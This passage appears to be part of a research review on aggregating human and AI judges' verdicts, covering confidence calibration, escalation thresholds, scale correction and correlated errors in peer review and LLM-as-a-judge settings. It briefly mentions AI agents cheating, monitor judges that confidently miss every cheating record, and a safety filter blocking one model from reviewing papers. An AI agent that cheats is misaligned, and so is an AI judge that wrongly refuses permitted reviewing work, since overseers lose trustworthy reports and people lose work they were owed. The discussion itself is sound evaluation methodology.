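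Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the ratings are reliable. But a long review can still be wrong, and the study doesn't test whether confident reviewers were right. Confident reviewers also hedged about as large a share of their sentences as unconfident ones. Reviews at confidence 1 had about 2 hedged sentences out of 12, and reviews at confidence 5 had about 5 out of 27, or between a sixth and a fifth in both cases.

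Confident reviewers are also slightly harsher. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.115 between confidence and score in 14,359 reviews for ICLR 2023, which means confidence accounts for only about 1% of the variance in scores. Confident reviewers may be harsher because it is easier to be sure that a paper contains a clear error than to be sure that it contains none. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports an average confidence of 3.58 for borderline papers that were accepted and 3.61 for those that were rejected.

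Haste seems to lower confidence a little. At NeurIPS 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and more generous, and their average confidence was about 0.1 points lower. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that these reviewers were more rushed. The experiment was too small to show whether the late reviews made the two committees agree less.

### Do confident reviewers agree more?

The most direct evidence that confidence ratings are informative also comes from ICLR 2023. Zahorodnii and colleagues found that the scores of two reviewers of the same paper correlated at 0.24 when their confidence was 2 and at 0.49 when it was 5, compared with 0.36 overall. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two reviews at confidence 5 would be about as reliable as six at confidence 2.

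However, only 10% of reviewers chose a 5. If they were spread randomly across papers, both reviewers chose a 5 in about 1% of pairs, or some 200. With that many pairs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but most papers won't have two such reviewers.

The higher correlation also doesn't prove that confident reviewers are more accurate. They may come from the same specialty and share its tastes, which would raise agreement without making them more accurate. Papers that make reviewers confident may also vary more in quality, which could raise the correlation by itself. Greater expertise didn't bring more agreement in the Norwegian funders' records, where hand-picked specialists disagreed more than general panel members. Few studies seem to have tested reviewers' confidence directly, and even fewer seem to have tested it against later outcomes such as citations.

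### Authors' forecasts

Authors' forecasts provide a clearer test of human calibration, because they can be given as percentages and later checked against the decisions. Before NeurIPS 2021 decided which papers to accept, the programme chairs asked authors how likely each of their papers was to get in. Beygelzimer and colleagues report a median forecast of about 70%, while the acceptance rate was 25.8%. If every author had answered 70%, their Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.39, about twice the 0.19 from answering 25.8% for every paper.

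Reviewing is noisy, which makes a 70% chance of acceptance look even less realistic. Even a paper that one committee accepted had only about a 50% chance of being accepted by another.

Authors were better at ranking their papers. When a conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher about two thirds of the time. Authors ranked their papers by scientific contribution, but *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) reports that these rankings matched the order of their acceptance forecasts in 92.6% of pairs for which an author gave different ranks and different forecasts.

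Authors were badly calibrated but had some ability to tell their papers apart. Reviewers may be less overconfident because they are not judging their own work.

### Three ways to measure an AI judge's confidence

A tester can gauge an AI judge's confidence by asking the judge to state it, by reading the probability the model assigned to the words of its verdict (its token probability), or by running the model several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. These measures aren't interchangeable. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

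Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared several signals on a task where a judge picks the better of two texts and human preferences serve as the answer key. They also introduced a signal of their own, called simulated annotators. They prompt the model up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. These are their results for GPT-4 Turbo:

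| Signal | ECE, chat answers | AUC, chat answers | ECE, summaries | AUC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Stated confidence and token probability overestimated accuracy equally, but token probability was much better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, a difference that expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure.

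The problem isn't limited to older models such as GPT-4 Turbo. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of seven frontier models failed a test of whether it carried usable information about their accuracy, and that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. However, those models were answering questions, not judging other systems' work.

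A judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs takes more compute to measure than its stated confidence, and is often less well calibrated. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges on four sets of paired answers. Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than agreement across ten runs in 23 of the 32 comparisons.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports tests in which people on a graduate course had GPT-4.1 answer hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the model's answers were the same, but in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The model's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, which implies that it was right in 52% of the high-agreement cases and about 35% of the others. High agreement made a correct answer more likely, but the model was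 still right far less often than an 80% majority suggests.

A judge's apparent calibration also depends on how hard the test is. In Radharapu and colleagues' study, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 to 0.078 on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, and 0.107 to 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. A judge that is always 90% sure looks well calibrated on a test where it gets 90% of the items right, but is overconfident on a harder test where it gets fewer right. Testers should therefore measure calibration on items as hard as the ones they care about.

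The study's remedy is a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its verdict is right. The probes were trained on verdicts that had been checked against an answer key. On JudgeBench, which was not in their training data, they gave lower ECEs than stated confidence for all eight judges. On RewardBench they underestimated the chance that a verdict was right and mostly did worse than stated confidence. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders.

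### Passing on the doubtful verdicts

Instead of taking confidence at face value, a tester can use labelled data to find out how much confidence is enough. Jung and colleagues start with a few hundred items whose human preferences they know. They then

1. record the judge's verdict and confidence on each item;
2. set a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the verdicts above it disagree with people;
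3. calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, to allow for the limited number of items;
4. lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper bound exceeds the target.

On new items, they accept verdicts with confidence above the threshold and pass the remaining items to a stronger model, which has its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the item gets no automatic verdict.

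The upper bound depends on the amount of labelled data. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. If 12 of 200 verdicts above a threshold disagree with people, the rate is 6% and the 90% upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 3 of 50 disagree, the rate is still 6%, but the upper bound is about 13%, so the threshold fails.

With these settings, the procedure is guaranteed to choose, in at least 90% of cases, thresholds at which accepted verdicts agree with people at least 90% of the time. On summaries, it met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while accepting verdicts on 55.7% of items. Simply accepting every verdict for which GPT-4's confidence was above 0.9 met the target in only 42% of splits.

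The guarantee assumes that the labelled items come from the same distribution as the new ones. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption in one way, by using labelled answers from some chatbots and new answers from others, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. Their test didn't cover a change of judge. A threshold chosen for one version of a model may be wrong for the next, because successive versions of Claude and Gemini differ so much in harshness.

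Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement with people generally falls as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this isn't always true, even with simulated annotators. In principle, when the assumption doesn't hold, the method should mainly accept fewer verdicts, because its search stops at the first threshold that fails. But Jin and colleagues report meeting the targets more often after training a small network to rank verdicts by how likely people were to agree with them.

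Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only average agreement with people across all accepted verdicts. This is weak protection when the important verdict is rare. If 2% of agents' records contain cheating, a judge that confidently clears every record will agree with accurate human checkers 98% of the time and miss every case. Someone looking for cheating would need separate targets for missed cases and false alarms, and enough labelled examples of records with and without cheating.

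### Weighting scores by confidence

A panel can also keep every score but give confident judges more influence. Suppose three reviewers score a paper 4, 7 and 7, with confidence ratings of 5, 2 and 2. The plain average is 6.0. Weighting by confidence gives

(5 × 4 + 2 × 7 + 2 × 7) / (5 + 2 + 2) = 48 / 9 = 5.3

If the cut-off is 5.5, the paper goes from accepted to rejected.

Whether weighting by confidence is an improvement depends on how accurate the confident reviewer is. Zahorodnii and colleagues show that when judges' errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to each judge's error variance. Weights of 5 and 2 are therefore ideal if a reviewer at confidence 2 has 2.5 times the error variance of a reviewer at confidence 5.

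The ICLR 2023 correlations suggest a similar ratio. If quality has a variance of 1, a reliability of 0.24 implies an error variance of 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.2, and a reliability of 0.49 implies 0.51 / 0.49 = 1.0. The ratio is about 3, so the confidence ratings would happen to make good weights. But if all three reviewers are equally accurate, weighting by confidence hurts about as much as it would otherwise help.

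| Error variance of the average score | Plain average | Weighted 5, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with confidence, as the ICLR correlations suggest | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Every reviewer has an error variance of 2 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Ratings this far apart are unusual. For a panel with ratings of 4, 4 and 3, weighting by confidence changes little in either case. Because confident reviewers are slightly harsher, weighting also tends to lower scores a little, which matters when the cut-off is fixed. A 2017 model by MacKay and colleagues uses confidence ratings as part of a correction for harsh and lenient reviewers.

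The case for weighting by stated confidence is weaker for AI judges. When the AUC is near 0.55, as for GPT-4 Turbo, stated confidence provides little information about accuracy. Models may also use the confidence scale differently. If one model always reports 9 out of 10 and another always reports 5, the first gets almost twice the weight on every item, however accurate it is. Measuring each model's confidence relative to its own usual level would avoid this, but testing whether the adjusted confidence predicts accuracy requires an answer key.

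A reviewer's past accuracy is a more direct basis for weighting their scores than their stated confidence. At a 2023 neuroscience conference where each abstract had about nine reviews, Zahorodnii and colleagues weighted reviewers by how close their scores on other abstracts had been to the average score. This reduced the squared error in predicting an abstract's average score from 0.055 to 0.046. But in simulations with only three reviews per paper, a similar method did worse than a plain average. Weighting reviewers this way also gives more weight to those who agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

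### Disagreement as a warning sign

The level of agreement among a panel's members is another measure of confidence, and it doesn't depend on any judge's stated confidence. On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine agreed, but on only 63.1% of the 681 items on which they disagreed.

People who rechecked every item on which at least one model dissented would have read 68% of the items and seen about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%. Reading the same number of randomly chosen items would have turned up 68% of the errors. As a yes-or-no signal, unanimity had an AUC of about 0.65, so it was informative, but people would still have had to recheck most items on this task. A smaller panel would be unanimous more often, which would leave less to recheck but let more errors through.

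Some of the flagged items may have no clear answer. Disagreement among the models correlated at 0.30 with disagreement among the human annotators. Jung and colleagues similarly found that human annotators agreed less on the chat answers that their confidence threshold excluded. An average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those answers, compared with 90.2% on the answers their method did judge. Sending such an item to one person may just replace the panel's uncertainty with that person's opinion, so it would be better to ask several people or record that the item is disputed.

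People who check only the disagreements will miss the other 29 errors, which were on unanimous items, and never learn how common such errors are. They could estimate the rate by also checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts. In Kohli's data, checking 100 of them would have uncovered about nine errors.

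## Can scores be corrected for harsh and lenient judges?

*Scale correction* means subtracting each judge's offset (general harshness or leniency) from their scores. The offset is hard to estimate from a judge's average score, because a low average can come from a harsh judge or from weak papers. Conference reviewers read too few papers to give a good estimate, and at NeurIPS their offsets were small anyway. AI judges differ far more in harshness, but their offsets are easy to measure because they can all score the same items.

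### Comparing judges on a shared paper

Some panels shift each judge's scores so that all judges have the same average. This is unfair to papers whose judge received a strong batch. A better method compares judges' scores on papers they have both read.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 4 | – |
| Judge B | – | 7 | 8 |
| Judge B on A's scale | – | 4 | 5 |

A gave paper 1 a 6, and B gave paper 3 an 8. Both scored paper 2, and B gave it three points more than A did. If B is three points more lenient, B's 8 is equivalent to a 5 from A, and paper 1 is better than paper 3 despite its lower raw score.

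This correction depends entirely on two scores for one paper. If A and B are equally strict on average, but A misunderstood paper 2 and B liked it unusually well, then the three-point gap is individual error and the correction ranks the wrong paper first.

With the 2014 NeurIPS variances (0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for individual error), a correction based on one shared paper adds more error than it removes. The raw difference between papers 1 and 3 contains two individual errors and two offsets, so its error variance is 2 × 1.27 + 2 × 0.24 = 3.02. The correction removes the offsets but adds two individual errors from paper 2, which raises the error variance to 4 × 1.27 = 5.08. With *n* shared papers, the corrected variance is 2 × 1.27 × (1 + 1/*n*), which is below 3.02 only when *n* is at least six, but NeurIPS reviewers read at most five papers.

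### Correcting part of the gap

The remedy is to correct for only part of the apparent offset. John Platt introduced a method of this kind at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) in 2002 and wrote it up with Chris Burges in 2012. Their regularised least-squares model looks for the qualities and offsets that best fit the scores, but adds a penalty for large offsets. In simplified form, it minimises

sum of (score − quality − offset)² + λ × sum of offset²

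With λ at zero, the model believes every apparent offset. With a very large λ, it makes no correction.

For the 2013 conference, Hong Ge, Max Welling and Zoubin Ghahramani turned this into a Bayesian model. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence independently arrived at almost the same one. They had about 6,000 scores from which to estimate the quality of 1,678 papers and the offsets of 1,474 reviewers, which is fewer than two scores per unknown. They therefore assumed that qualities, offsets and individual errors each follow a bell curve, so they had to fit only four numbers: the average score and the three variances.

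Their version is a Gaussian process, which treats all the scores as one set of correlated quantities. Two scores for the same paper have a covariance of 1.28 because both reflect the paper's quality, and two scores from the same reviewer have a covariance of 0.24 because both include that reviewer's offset. The model uses these covariances and the actual scores to calculate the most likely offset for each reviewer, then subtracts it. The corrected score still contains individual error.

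With the 2014 variances, the model estimates from the three papers above that B is only about 0.6 points more lenient than A, so Paper 3 stays ahead. The order would change only if the variance of the offsets reached about 2.5, ten times the 2014 figure.

The size of the correction also depends on how many papers a reviewer has read. Suppose a reviewer scores four papers, each with two other reviews, and averages one point below the level expected from those other reviews. The model's estimate of the reviewer's harshness is only about 0.35 points. If the reviewer had scored 80 papers, the estimate would be about 0.9 points. Grant panels can come close to the second case. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the Swiss National Science Foundation uses an offset model of this type, and simulates the foundation's process with ten reviewers who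 each score 80 proposals.

Even perfect correction would have added little at NeurIPS in 2014, where differences in how harsh or lenient reviewers were made up about 9% of the variance in scores. If the part of the scores that reviewers share reflects only a paper's true quality, the average of three reviews correlates with quality at 0.85. Removing the differences in harshness would raise the correlation to 0.87, about as much as adding half a reviewer per paper.

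The conference's area chairs saw the corrected and raw scores side by side and used both, according to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), a blog post about the model. Using both seems sensible, given how uncertain the corrections are. John Langford, who helped run the ICML conference in 2012, reported that his team had tried to correct for reviewers' differences and "generally found it significantly harmful".

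### Adding stated confidence

MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, a paper they revised for publication in 2017, estimate offsets and use stated confidence at the same time. Each assessor gives a score and an uncertainty, chosen so that the assessor thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the right score lies within that distance. The method then finds the qualities and offsets that minimise

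sum of (score − quality − offset)² / uncertainty²

A score with half the uncertainty therefore counts four times as much. The formula does not penalize large offsets, so it relies on plenty of overlap between assessors.

Correcting for harsh and lenient judges requires, at a minimum, a chain of shared items linking every assessor to every other. If two groups of assessors have no items in common, you could add five points to the estimated quality of every item one group scored, subtract five from that group's assessor offsets, and fit the scores equally well. Weak links are also a problem in practice. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) maps which reviewers assessed the same papers in 2015 and shows a poorly connected cluster made up mostly of reinforcement learning specialists.

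MacKay and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with 3,000 items and 15 assessors. With two assessors per item, plain averages had a mean error of about 10 points out of 100, and plain averaging needed more than six assessors per item to reduce that error to 6 points. Correcting for offsets alone achieved this with two or three, and also using the assessors' confidence removed about one more point. These conditions were very favourable because offsets varied as much as quality did, each assessor scored at least 400 items, and the assessors' stated uncertainties were always accurate.

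The team then used data adapted from a university's funding competition, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals, with two scores per proposal. Switching from plain averages to the full method would have replaced five of the ten proposals selected for grants.

It is hard to tell which list was better. Estimating an offset for each assessor roughly halved the squared error left after fitting the scores. The extra parameters would have reduced it by about a quarter even if all assessors were equally harsh, so some probably were harsher than others. But a Bayesian comparison of the methods favored plain averaging only slightly, and the result changed with the assumptions. The corrected scores still had an uncertainty of about eight points, so only the top three proposals were reasonably sure of a place in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the competition needed a better plan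 for assigning proposals to assessors, and that no later correction could make up for the lack of one.

Weighting scores by confidence adds a risk, since an overconfident assessor influences both the estimated qualities and everyone else's offsets. In the funding data, assessors marked their confidence only as high, medium or low, so MacKay and colleagues guessed how to convert these labels into weights. Their guess made a high-confidence score count about nine times as much as a low-confidence one. At NeurIPS in 2013, Ge and colleagues found that adding reviewers' confidence to their model did not improve its predictions of scores they had held back.

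### When the distortion isn't a simple offset

Judges can differ in more complicated ways. One may use only the middle of the scale, while another makes fine distinctions among good papers but gives all weak papers nearly the same score. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, examine how useful scores are if each reviewer may distort the scale in any way that still gives better papers higher scores.

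Their simplest case has two papers and two reviewers, who each read one paper at random. They prove that no fixed rule, such as choosing the paper with the higher score, can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of scales. A rule that includes some chance can. It usually chooses the paper with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is larger:

probability of choosing the higher score = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

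Suppose paper 1 is better than paper 2. A lenient reviewer would score them 9 and 8, and a strict reviewer would score them 3 and 2.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Gap | Chance that the rule chooses paper 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer reads paper 1 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 93.8% |
| Lenient reviewer reads paper 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8.3% |

In this example, the new rule is right 51.0% of the time, compared with half the time for always choosing the paper with the higher score. It works because both reviewers would score paper 1 higher than paper 2, so a gap in the right direction is always larger than a gap in the wrong direction.

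The result refutes the common belief that when reviewers' scales are unknown, only the order of each reviewer's scores carries information. But it has less practical value, because the gain can be tiny, as in this example, and few authors would accept a conference that sometimes deliberately chose the lower-scoring paper.

### Rankings instead of ratings

A simpler way to handle unknown scales is to ask each judge to rank the items. A ranking doesn't depend on how harsh or lenient the judge is, or on how the judge interprets a 7.

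In 2016, NeurIPS tried having reviewers rank papers as well as score them. Reviewers first scored papers from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with instructions to give a 3 or higher only to the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of scores were that high. Reviewers who had read two papers gave both the same score on a given criterion more than 30% of the time. After the reviews were in, 2,189 reviewers ranked the papers they had read. Ranking broke the ties, and Shah and colleagues found that reviewers agreed about as well on rankings as on scores.

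Comparing a reviewer's rankings with their scores can also expose careless work. Forty-four reviewers ranked one paper below another even though they scored it higher on all four criteria. In 349 cases, a reviewer reported a fatal flaw in a paper but ranked it above one without such a flaw. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting both scores and rankings.

Rankings do lose information about how good papers are in absolute terms. A reviewer with four weak papers still has to put one of them first. In the earlier example, A ranks paper 1 above paper 2 and B ranks paper 3 above paper 2. Papers 1 and 3 can't be compared from those rankings, though scores would allow a guess.

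A statistical model can link rankings if enough of them overlap. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. An item with strength 3 should beat an item with strength 1 three times out of four. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) recommends this model for a proposed first round in which researchers sort short summaries of papers. It estimates that sorting ten summaries takes about an hour and scoring one takes 15 minutes, so twenty sorts per paper would take the same total time as eight scores per paper. However, nobody has measured how accurately people would sort these summaries.

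AI judges can make thousands of comparisons, so they can produce a full ranking more easily than people can. But some models favour whichever answer comes first in a comparison. A ranking also can't show how many items are acceptable. For example, it can show which record in a batch is most suspicious, but not whether any agent cheated.

### Why correction matters more for AI judges

Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers on a ten-point scale, and the reviewers' average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The variance of those six averages is 3.8, about 16 times the offset variance at NeurIPS in 2014. If A and B differed as much as these AI reviewers do, and the other variances stayed the same, the Bayesian model would estimate a gap of 2.2 points between them and put paper 1 narrowly ahead after all.

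AI judges also differ in severity when they mark essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve AI judges mark the same essays from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. Their severity differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and these differences accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores. On a set of English-language essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient AI judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

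These differences decide the outcome when a panel has a fixed cut-off. Suppose a paper needs an average rating of 6 ("weak accept"). The three most generous reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' study would give the average paper a mean of 8.1, and the three strictest would give it 4.9.

When every judge scores every item, consistent harshness or leniency doesn't affect the ranking, but missing verdicts can distort it. Google's safety filter blocked Gemini 4 Argon from reviewing three of the 150 papers. Argon's ratings were close to the panel's average, so its absence would hardly have changed those papers' scores. If the strictest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had failed to review a paper, the panel's average for that paper would have risen by about half a point, regardless of the paper's quality.

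The offsets of AI judges are much easier to estimate. If all the judges score the same items, each judge's offset is the difference between its average and the panel's. If AI judges had the individual error found at NeurIPS and scored the same 150 papers, the estimated gap between two judges would typically be off by about 0.13 points. Reviews in Leysen and colleagues' study cost 5.8 cents each on average, so scoring 150 papers with one more judge would cost about nine dollars.

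Correcting for the spread of a judge's scores as well, by dividing them by their standard deviation, can badly distort the panel's results when a model's scores hardly vary. In Guo's study, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers the same rating. After this adjustment, the remaining paper would be 4.8 standard deviations from the model's average, and that one rating could outweigh the rest of the panel.

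Many-facet Rasch models offer a more careful approach. They don't assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. As *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to ratings of summaries,

log(odds of a rating one level higher) = quality − judge's severity − criterion's severity − difficulty of that step

Suppose one judge is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. A judge whose severity is one unit higher would choose the 4 over the 3 only 27% of the time. The model still assumes that each judge is equally severe on all items. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies a similar model to ratings of hateful comments, treats a poor fit as evidence about the judges or the questions rather than a reason to adjust the model. A judge whose scores fit the model badly may be harsh on some kinds of items and lenient on others.

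### What correction can't fix

A single offset fails when a judge's leniency depends on the kind of item. When papers stated that their authors had used no AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average score of 8.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 4.3. When papers stated that AI had done all the work, Flash's average fell by 4.1 points and Sonnet's by only 0.4, leaving the two almost level. Correcting Flash's scores on the second set by its extra leniency on the first would make it look almost four points harsher than Sonnet.

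Human reviewers may have a milder version of this problem. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers across 55 topics and six years. Among papers with an average score near 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. The typical gap between two topics at that score was only 6 percentage points in 2026, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 if each topic had 75 papers and a 30% acceptance rate. Topic still mattered in a test that controlled for score and year. But Xu and colleagues can't tell whether reviewers in different fields use the scale differently or whether area chairs know something that isn't reflected in the scores.

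Offsets also go out of date when a developer replaces a model, and the old correction could make the new version's scores less accurate. To address this, testers can have each new version score a fixed set of items before it joins the panel. These items should resemble the ones the panel will judge, since a judge that is lenient on research papers may not be lenient on records of agents' actions.

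Finally, scale correction uses only the differences between judges, so it can't remove harshness or any other error that they all share.

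## Which ways of combining verdicts work when judges share errors?

Most rules for combining verdicts treat judges as independent. When judges share errors, these rules do little better than a plain vote, and some do worse. Rules that model the shared errors can do better, but they depend on assumptions that the verdicts alone can't confirm. In several recent tests, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel, though identifying that judge requires an answer key.

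### Means, medians and majority votes

The mean gives every judge the same weight. No other weighted average is more accurate if the judges' errors are independent and equally large. But taking the mean does not remove error that the judges share.

The median protects a panel against one judge that fails badly. Suppose a paper deserves a 5. Two judges give it a 5 and a third malfunctions and gives it a 1. The mean is 3.7 and the median is 5. *RoPoLL*, a paper from the ICML conference, shows that a single corrupted judge can bias an ordinary average without limit, while a robust estimate tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. (On a scale from 1 to 10 there is a limit, since one judge in three can move the mean by at most three points.)

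The median protects a panel against one bad score, but not when most of the judges make the same mistake. If a fake citation impresses two of three judges and the scores are 5, 8 and 8, the median is 8, which is further than the mean of 7 from the score of the judge who wasn't fooled. The median is also less accurate than the mean when errors are independent and normally distributed. In that case, the median of three scores is only as accurate as the mean of about 2.2 scores.

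When judges agree closely, the choice of how to combine their scores hardly matters. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models scored the diagnoses that ten other models had made from patient records. The team used the mean because the judges agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage. By comparing the panel with 300 expert scores, the team also found that the three judges were consistently stricter than human experts, which neither the mean nor the median could have shown.

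Majority vote is the usual way to combine categorical verdicts. It assumes that every judge deserves equal weight and that their errors are independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that errors in stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek correlated at 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The 64.9% figure implies that a typical model was right about 60% of the time by itself, so voting did not improve accuracy.

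### Weighting judges by accuracy

A natural improvement is to give more accurate judges more influence. For independent judges who are equally accurate on both verdicts, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give a formula equivalent to

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so it takes three of the weaker judges to outvote the stronger one. This outcome is correct if the judges' errors are independent, because three weaker judges who agree against the stronger one will be right 59% of the time.

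Now suppose the three weaker judges always give the same verdict. They then amount to one judge, and when they disagree with the stronger judge, the stronger judge is right 79% of the time. The formula still gives the three judges' verdict, because accuracy figures don't show whether judges make the same errors.

A panel with badly chosen weights can also be less accurate than its strongest model alone. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) simulated two models that shared 24 votes on each question, and compared the result with giving all 24 votes to the stronger model. When the weaker model had 18 of the votes, pooling lowered accuracy once that model was about 2 points less accurate than the stronger one. With an even split, pooling lowered accuracy once the gap reached about 12 points, and at a gap of 30 points it lowered accuracy by 14 points.

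### Dawid-Skene, or estimating accuracy without an answer key

Accuracy weights require an answer key. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the judges' accuracy and the correct verdicts together, using only the judges' verdicts. It works as follows:

1. Guess the correct verdict on each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and count how often each judge gives each verdict when the guess is "yes" and when it is "no". These counts are the judge's estimated error rates.
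3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each verdict on each item. Judges with low error rates now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If judges' errors are independent, agreement is a sign of accuracy, because judges who track the truth will agree with each other more than judges who guess. But judges who make the same mistakes also agree with each other, so a method that relies on agreement can't distinguish them from accurate judges.

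For example, suppose judges A, B and C each give one of two possible verdicts on 100 items. A and B always give the same verdict and are right on 70 items. C errs independently of them and is right on 90. C then agrees with A and B on 66 items: 63 where all three are right and 3 where all three are wrong.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 100% |
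| C | 90% | 66% |

A and B win every majority vote, so the method starts by taking their verdicts as the truth. Measured against those verdicts, A and B are never wrong and C often is, so step 3 gives A and B all the influence. Repeating the steps changes nothing. The final verdicts are right 70% of the time, while C alone is right 90% of the time.

Real blocs of judges don't agree this closely, and Dawid-Skene sometimes helps. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. Compared with a majority vote, it raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.5% on a set of toxic comments and from 60.0% to 70.5% on summaries. On two sets of paired chatbot answers, where judges had to pick the better or the safer one, it lowered accuracy from about 70% to about 55%, barely better than a coin toss. Without an answer key, a user would not have known whether the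 method had raised or lowered accuracy.

Step 3 can go wrong even with perfect estimates of every judge's error rates, because it multiplies their evidence as if the judges were independent. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with two judges who usually vote alike and one who usually votes differently. When one of the similar pair votes "no" and the other two judges vote "yes", the true probability of "yes" is 4%, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 97%.

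That combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400, so the example is less serious than it looks. Across all eight possible combinations, the paper's probabilities imply that the independence rule is wrong on 16.2% of items and the best possible rule on 13.8%. Assuming independence distorts the stated confidence much more than it reduces overall accuracy.

### Weighting judges by how their errors correlate

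If an answer key reveals which judges fail together, a panel can give those judges less weight. Suppose three judges' errors each have variance 1. The errors of A and B correlate at 0.8, and C's are independent of both. Give A and B a weight of *w* each, which leaves 1 − 2*w* for C. The variance of the combined error is

2*w*² + 2 × 0.8*w*² + (1 − 2*w*)² = 3.6*w*² + (1 − 2*w*)²

This is smallest when *w* = 4 / 15.2 = 0.26, so C gets 0.47.

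| | Weights for A, B and C | Error variance | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Without B | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Best weights | 0.26, 0.26, 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| If all three were independent | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

The best weights lower the error variance only from 0.51 to 0.47, about a fifth of the way to what three independent judges would achieve. Dropping B works slightly better than averaging all three equally. Reweighting can keep a panel from counting the same opinion twice, but the panel still has fewer than three independent opinions.

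The calculation also becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimated correlations when judges differ in accuracy. Suppose there are only two judges, B's errors have twice the variance of A's, and the errors correlate at 0.8. The best weights are then 1.18 for A and −0.18 for B. B's weight is negative because its score mostly shows which way A is likely to have erred. These weights give an error variance only about 2% lower than A's alone. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same weights give an error variance 15% higher than A's alone. For a panel of nine, the rule needs 36 correlations, one for each pair of judges.

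### Modelling the hidden cause

Another approach is to model the cause of the shared error, which correlation weights take as given. Suppose judge A adds one undeserved point to every long answer and judge B adds two. A long answer that deserves a 6 gets a 7 from A and an 8 from B. Averaging gives 7.5, but doubling A's score and subtracting B's gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, the score the answer deserves.

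A combining rule can therefore sometimes remove shared error, as long as judges have it to different degrees. But doing so amplifies their individual errors. An average of A and B has half the individual error variance of a single judge, while this combination has five times the variance of a single judge. It also requires knowing the size of each judge's bias.

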